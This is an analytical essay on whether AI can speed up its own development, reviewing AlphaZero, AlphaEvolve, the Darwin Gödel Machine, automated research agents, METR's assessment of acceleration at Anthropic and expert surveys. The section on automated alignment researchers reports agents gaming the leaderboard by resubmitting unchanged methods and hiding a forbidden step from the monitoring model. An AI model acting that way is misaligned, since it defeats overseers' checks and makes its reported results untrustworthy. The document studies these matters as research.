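AlphaZero is an early case of rapid self-improvement. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. Its neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The network improves in a loop:

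1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, guided by the network, and so usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
2. At the end, the rules of the game determine the result.
3. A training step brings the network's estimates closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to those that the search produced.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

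AlphaZero's gains carry over from one round of training to the next because a better network improves the search, and a better search produces better training data for the network. AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program in under two hours of training. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested each new version against the best so far and kept it only if it won 55 per cent of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network. It probably didn't need the test because every game could be scored correctly from the rules.

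But people had designed the network, the search and the training method, and AlphaZero never changed any of them. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each game, so the chess version had not learned shogi. Its skill at chess helped it improve further at chess, but not design a better learning program.

### A search that speeds up its own training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, extends this approach to any problem where a computer can run and score a proposed program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's method to natural selection. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model then alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the model works from the best of these in the next round.

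Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one operation 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1 per cent. VentureBeat points out that this improved the systems that power AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip, and the chip's designers checked the change. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's method of scheduling work recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide.

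Speeding up the operation by 23 per cent cut training time by only 1 per cent, which is an example of the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes. The operation must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 per cent. On a three-month training run, a saving of 1 per cent is less than a day. If each new model found one more saving of this size, it would take 69 models to halve the training time.

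That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a company can run AlphaEvolve on many parts of its system at once. Google DeepMind also says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to speed up such an operation from weeks of expert effort to days. But the figures do not show that faster training made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement, which an accelerating loop would require.

People also chose the targets and wrote the evaluators, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) finds that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it towards valid solutions.

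### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to what Good imagined, because it edits its own code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody found a practical way to build one, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. Each round has four steps:

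1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, perhaps with a better tool for editing files.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. It adds the agent to the archive if the results are good enough, and otherwise discards it.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that its agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a software-repair test, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. According to a summary of the paper, this took 80 rounds and brought the agent close to the 53 per cent scored by an open-source agent that people had designed.

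Each agent inherits its parent's code, so gains carry over. But a system that makes many attempts and keeps the best will raise its score even if it learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Bai and colleagues checked for this in their robot experiments. When they allowed for the number of attempts on each side, revising an earlier program beat starting afresh five times out of eight, down from eight out of eight. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent is probably too large to be luck, though the number of attempts may have contributed to it.

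The agent's language model never changes, nor do the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The loop can therefore improve only the tools and instructions around the model, and Ord expects those gains to run out soon. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's score on programming tests poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve, even though taking the tests and improving agents both consist of writing code. This is some evidence against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which says that a more capable system is proportionately better at designing its successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gets better results by judging each agent on its descendants' performance, but it must first produce and test some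 of them.

### Fifty-two times faster at one task

Anthropic gives its new models the same engineering task. They receive a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and have to make that program run as fast as possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the results in *Automating AI Research* and adds that a person should need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

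| Date | Model | Average speed-up of the program |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

The models have clearly become much better at this task, but the 52-fold figure measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster research goes. It also depends on how slow the original program was. If a person can make that program four times as fast in a working day, it had a lot of room for improvement. AlphaEvolve saved only 1 per cent on Gemini's training code, which experts had presumably already worked hard to improve.

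The human figure covers only the first fourfold gain, so it does not show how far a good engineer would get in a month. Every model starts from the same slow program, so no model builds on an earlier one's work. The table records how much Anthropic's models have improved, by whatever means, and does not measure a self-improvement loop.

Writing fast code is also only part of AI research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes the same point about programming in general, arguing that eight times as much code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research.

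PostTrainBench is a somewhat broader test in which agents must improve small language models by training them further. By April 2026, according to Clark, the best agents scored between 25 and 28 per cent, while the developers' own trained versions of the models scored 51 per cent. The agents had a fixed time limit and the developers did not, so the comparison may understate what the agents could do.

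### Automated researchers with a scoreboard

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a research problem with more room for ideas, which was to correct bad habits in language models. They chose ten, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent does the following:

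1. It reads a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. It submits its code to another AI model, which checks that the method follows the rules.
4. It trains a small language model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate program, which scores it on three to five benchmarks and posts the result.

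The scoring is hard to cheat. A method scores zero if it fails to improve results on even one of the benchmarks, and the program disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities. The agents never see the test questions and do not know that one further benchmark exists.

On all ten problems, the leading method also improved performance on the hidden benchmark. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used. But when the agents had only one benchmark to aim at, the gains did not generalise.

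For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one of seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, and picking the highest favours lucky results, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. This may be less because of the researchers' ability than because untested ideas are worth little in this field.

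In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results. The agents seemed to need no further guidance, although people had written the literature they read and picked the problems and benchmarks.

The gains carried over from round to round because agents could extend one another's code, which is the memetic route that Genewein and colleagues describe. The agents themselves got no better at research, because they were training small models and not the model they ran on. In an early follow-up, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the result scored close to the released model on the ten problems. This is close to agents improving the model they run on, since Opus 4.8 is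 also the model behind the agents in the main experiment. However, the training improved the model's behaviour rather than its ability to do research.

The monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. For example, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, or hid a forbidden step from the model that checked the code. The true share may be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cheating.

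### Research without a scoreboard

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that the nature of its data had changed. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and more money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review conference submissions.

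They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical fault. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled those that Kirgis and colleagues had started with.

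The problems began when early results were disappointing. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of results from small artificial tests. With 110 hours left, it tried no new approaches and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

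The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. These reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human authors later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

The agents behaved like the adults in Gopnik's experiment, who avoided every black block after a single penalty. Those adults made the mistake even though they had all had childhoods, which weakens the argument that the agents made it because they lack the taste for exploration that a childhood provides.

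Kirgis and colleagues also tried self-improvement on a small scale. After some pilot runs, they asked another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to revise the software around the agents so that the same failures would not recur. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was one of the failures it was supposed to correct. However, Anthropic had deliberately limited this model's abilities in AI research, so this may not have been a fair test.

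Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on their own research and used far more computing power than the AI. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is close. However, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan to test some newer models, which might do better.

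### Programmers who misjudge their own speed

Most AI systems that contribute to research now work alongside people, so it also matters how much they speed those people up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

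The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast even larger savings, averaging nearly 40 per cent.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about cause and effect, but only for programmers who know their projects extremely well, work on projects with high standards, and use AI tools from early 2025.

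METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the newcomers.

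METR thinks the true saving is larger, because the programmers most enthusiastic about AI increasingly refused to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A re-analysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support. It estimates a saving of 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on the tasks where programmers had expected AI to help most. If the withheld tasks were of that kind, the trial understates the effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says recent models appear to speed programmers up materially. This seems likely, but the trial alone cannot establish it.

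Skilled programmers were wrong about whether AI was helping them, and that finding may hold up longer than the finding that it slowed them down. Programming is one of the activities in which AI is strongest. People's impressions of whether AI is helping would probably be no more reliable in research, where it is harder to say when a task is finished.

### Whether the loop needs general intelligence

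AlphaZero is the only specialist among these systems, and it could not do AI research. AlphaEvolve and the later agents all use broad language models, so their results cannot show that a specialist would be enough. But they count against a stricter version of the premise that an explosion needs general intelligence, because a system with uneven abilities and no body or childhood can evidently do a good deal of AI research when it has a reliable score to optimise.

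How far that could drive a software loop depends on how much of AI research has such a score. Clark thinks the field advances mostly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He doubts that AI can yet produce radically new ideas, but expects it could advance itself without them, though more slowly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much leading AI development depends on open-ended research. If a fifth of the work needed human judgement, Thorstad's bottleneck would limit research to five times its present speed. Five years of progress in one year would be dramatic, but the pace could not keep rising until machines took over the last fifth too.

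Nobody has really tested whether AI can choose good questions, because people set the goal in all these experiments. Within a given question, AI seems better at choosing what to try than the Georgetown workshop's division between engineering and scientific work would suggest. Chen's agents did as well with their own ideas as with human ones. Kirgis's agents began with sensible hypotheses but failed later, when they had to decide what a poor result meant and whether to start again.

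Judging finished work is another weak point, though perhaps not a permanent one. If the AI reviewers in the Kirgis experiment can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents to satisfy them, and the agents might improve quickly. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might reject good ones too. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, because most safety research lacks the clear measures that capabilities research has. Chen and colleagues made progress on safety by choosing problems that already had good benchmarks. On safety problems without such benchmarks, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research can contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave everyone confident in a wrong result.

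None of these weaknesses is obviously connected with bodies, but one could still slow the loop. The agents had little sense of how much they could do in six days. Kirgis and colleagues suspect this is because the agents learned from text written by people, who work at a very different speed. Practice on long projects might correct this, but if each project takes six days to produce a result, the agents have to wait six days for each lesson.

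## Records from inside AI laboratories

A company that trains a leading model has to do the parts of research that most experiments leave out, such as choosing the questions. If AI speeds up the whole process, models should improve faster each year. The companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders have mostly seen what the companies chose to publish. In the second half of 2026, however, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

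### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up is due to AI, and whether anything is likely to stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work on the assessment at roughly two and a half full-time posts. METR's researchers held about fifteen interviews inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October.

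They also saw a great deal of data, including staff numbers, training compute, the efficiency of past algorithms, surveys of employees and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

METR could also see scores for models that Anthropic had not released, which anyone judging the company by its public products would have missed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

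METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

### About twice the earlier pace

The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR fitted separate growth rates to the scores before and after October 2025, and estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR judges that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

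The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices, and 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. The estimate can depend heavily on where the growth rate is assumed to change. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview earlier in the year, it found that growth became 1.9 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it came with the next model, Opus 4.6.

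The measured acceleration also depends on which companies are included. It was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the earlier growth rate may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a third faster than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.4. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company can copy ideas that already work while it is behind, but not once it is in front.

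A doubling is still the best single estimate, and METR had more information than anyone else outside the company. But the public evidence is also consistent with a much smaller change.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

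However, Anthropic could also have increased inputs other than training compute, such as staff or chips for experiments. Naam cites Imas and Garicano's finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's share uncertain. METR saw internal data that the two economists did not, but it had to withhold its reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

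Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the withheld evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole increase. They would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times once Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
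2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important, and computing power stays on its old path, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much in all.

Cotra means that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Having ten times as many people would be different, because they would get in one another's way.

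The second step assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ were 0.5, even unlimited labour could not double research effort, so AI could not have produced a speed-up of this size by adding labour alone. Either labour replaces experiments better than the pessimistic models suggest, which would make an explosion more plausible, or Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would mean that part of the acceleration depends on buying chips. The published evidence does not show which is true.

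Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees say. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they put their speed-up at about 12 times in October, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But according to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

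Another trial might not settle the matter. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they can no longer reliably measure working time for programmers who run several agents at once. They also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this increase, Kwa roughly estimates that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025, so Kwa's assumption may not hold for at least part of the period.

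### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where those relied on removed evidence.

Publishing everything might not have settled the argument, because much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how it fits together. But outsiders cannot interpret it for themselves, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

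Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic commercially, as he admits. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

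The public and private accounts have already differed in one case. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

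The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but Anthropic's safety policy makes a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI one of its thresholds. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The policy compares current progress with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, doubling that pace would not be enough to cross the threshold.

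### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post, it put the share at less than 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the index partly depends on the systems it measures.

If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would therefore have to come largely from help with the work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny adds that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers described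 "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change.

An earlier Anthropic staff survey shows how easily such figures can mislead. In February the company used the survey to support its claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions weakened the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

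OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work. Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives estimates of how often agents complete research tasks on their own.

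| Time the task would take a person | Agents' success rate in March 2026 | Agents' success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

That is rapid improvement, but an intern who finished about a third of day-long tasks unaided would need a lot of supervision. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

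OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and a researcher would be equally willing to lose the agents or 40 per cent of the team, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below Anthropic's figure of 12 times. The companies use different models, and the trade was hypothetical, but asking what people would give up may produce more careful answers than asking how much faster they feel.

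### Time horizons and real research tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to get a wide enough range. One contains software chores that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

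The result depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The margin of error on the first figure extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

Later models have made the problem worse. In May 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. To measure a model that can work for weeks, METR would need problems that take people weeks, and would have to pay people to solve them for comparison. METR's evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds that capabilities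 relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Naam compares benchmark estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete with data from real work. In real work, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts for unclear or impossible assignments, and about 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while someone who knows the particular field may finish up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check.

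Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do at work, but the claim that real progress is also much slower is less certain. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80 per cent of the time grew slowly between June and October. But in October OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 23 per cent of tasks half as long in March. If the two sets of tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be quickly getting better at occasionally finishing long tasks, but only slowly becoming reliable enough for people to stop checking them.

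### Why the public record can look steadier

The public ECI shows little sign of a recent doubling. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best ECI scores had been growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates also put Mythos Preview on the existing trend. The same model was well above the trend on Anthropic's own index.

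Both could be right. The public index tracks the best model from any company, so Anthropic could speed up while behind the leader without making the top score rise any faster. The AECI also uses a different set of tests. The public sees models late, too. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

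If the delay before release grows, it can hide much of an acceleration from the public, whereas a constant delay would only postpone the evidence. Suppose a company's internal score has been rising by 15 points a year and then starts to rise by 30. If the delay grows from three months to six over the following year, the internal score rises by 30 points that year, but the public sees a rise of less than 19, only a quarter more than before.

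A steady public trend is therefore weak evidence against a hidden acceleration at other companies, particularly over a few months, though none of this proves that one is under way. Outsiders could judge better if companies published when each model finished training as well as when it was released.

### A faster pace or a rising one

An explosion in the strict sense requires the pace to keep rising, so a doubling of speed is not yet one. METR's estimate is an average over about a year, and very different paths can have the same average. In the table, each company's score had been rising by 15 points a year before the change.

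| Path after the change | Gain in the first year | Gain in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| The pace jumps to 45 points a year, falls steadily back to 15 over the year and stays there | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| The pace doubles to 30 points a year and stays there | 30 points | 15 points |
| The pace climbs steadily, from 15 points a year to 45 after one year and 60 after eighteen months | 30 points | 26 points |

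After a year, all three companies have doubled their average pace. Halfway through that year, their scores differ by less than eight points, a difference that would be hard to interpret with only a few models and imperfect tests. Six months into the second year, the second and third companies are already about 11 points apart. If Anthropic is on one of these paths, its next few models should help show which.

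The standard growth model predicts the first path if AI gives researchers a fixed boost and then stops getting more useful. Progress speeds up at first, but the easy ideas run out sooner and the old pace gradually returns. Cotra points out that even holding the pace at double the old rate requires AI's contribution to keep growing. The second path therefore involves a feedback loop, but one too weak to make progress accelerate further. The third path requires a stronger loop, with returns to research (r) above 1 if chips stay fixed and AI does all the research. Cotra treats the third path as a reasonable default expectation, but one year's average is not enough to establish it.

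Scores alone would also not show whether the loop could continue without more chips. One would need to know how much labour and experimental computing power went into each improvement. If Anthropic's researchers become twice as productive every few months while its models' scores rise at a constant rate, ideas must be getting harder to find almost as fast as AI raises productivity. If the scores accelerate while computing power stays the same, the case for a software loop becomes much stronger. It would also help to know whether the time between starting one model and starting the next is getting shorter, since that interval limits how sudden an explosion can be.

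METR had access to some of this information and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new details arrived. Even without a bottleneck, progress could continue at a steady pace rather than accelerate.

### What the scores leave out

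METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. Its index relies on work that is easy to check, and METR is unsure how far gains on such tasks carry over to wider abilities. The index, the AECI, could therefore rise by 30 points in a year while robots remained just as clumsy. Even if the AECI starts rising faster, that is not evidence that AI's progress has sped up equally in handling fragile objects or in judging whether a failed experiment is worth repeating.

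That clumsiness need not slow the software loop because, if METR is right, AI systems without bodies have already helped to speed up Anthropic's research. But people worked with those systems and brought their own upbringing and judgement to the research, so the doubling does not show what the AI could achieve alone. Researchers could test this by having AI systems decide the same questions alongside them, such as which experiments to fund and which results to trust, and recording how often the AI's choices turned out better.

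## What experts expect

Few surveys have asked AI researchers directly about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* did, and it received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those it reached.

The survey showed some of the experts a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. Of these experts, 299 answered the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

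| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9 per cent |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20 per cent |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24 per cent |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24 per cent |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23 per cent |

Overall, 53 per cent of respondents thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being right, almost the same as the 54 per cent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But the argument concerns technology as a whole, so someone who expected AI software to improve explosively while drug trials and factory construction took as long as ever could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

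Other respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" already exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. The 10 per cent figure is weaker evidence against a sudden explosion than it looks, because the two years start only once machines can do every task, including plumbing and surgery. If AI first took over AI research and the resulting explosion then produced machines that could do everything else, most of the explosion would be over before the two years began.

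### Twenty-five interviews

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and spoke to the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' suggestions. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

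Seventeen experts described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes on research tasks under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Yet sixteen of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents later failed at roughly this task.

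Most participants working at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Former company researchers have seen the work from inside and no longer depend on it for a salary, but only four took part, and their views were mixed.

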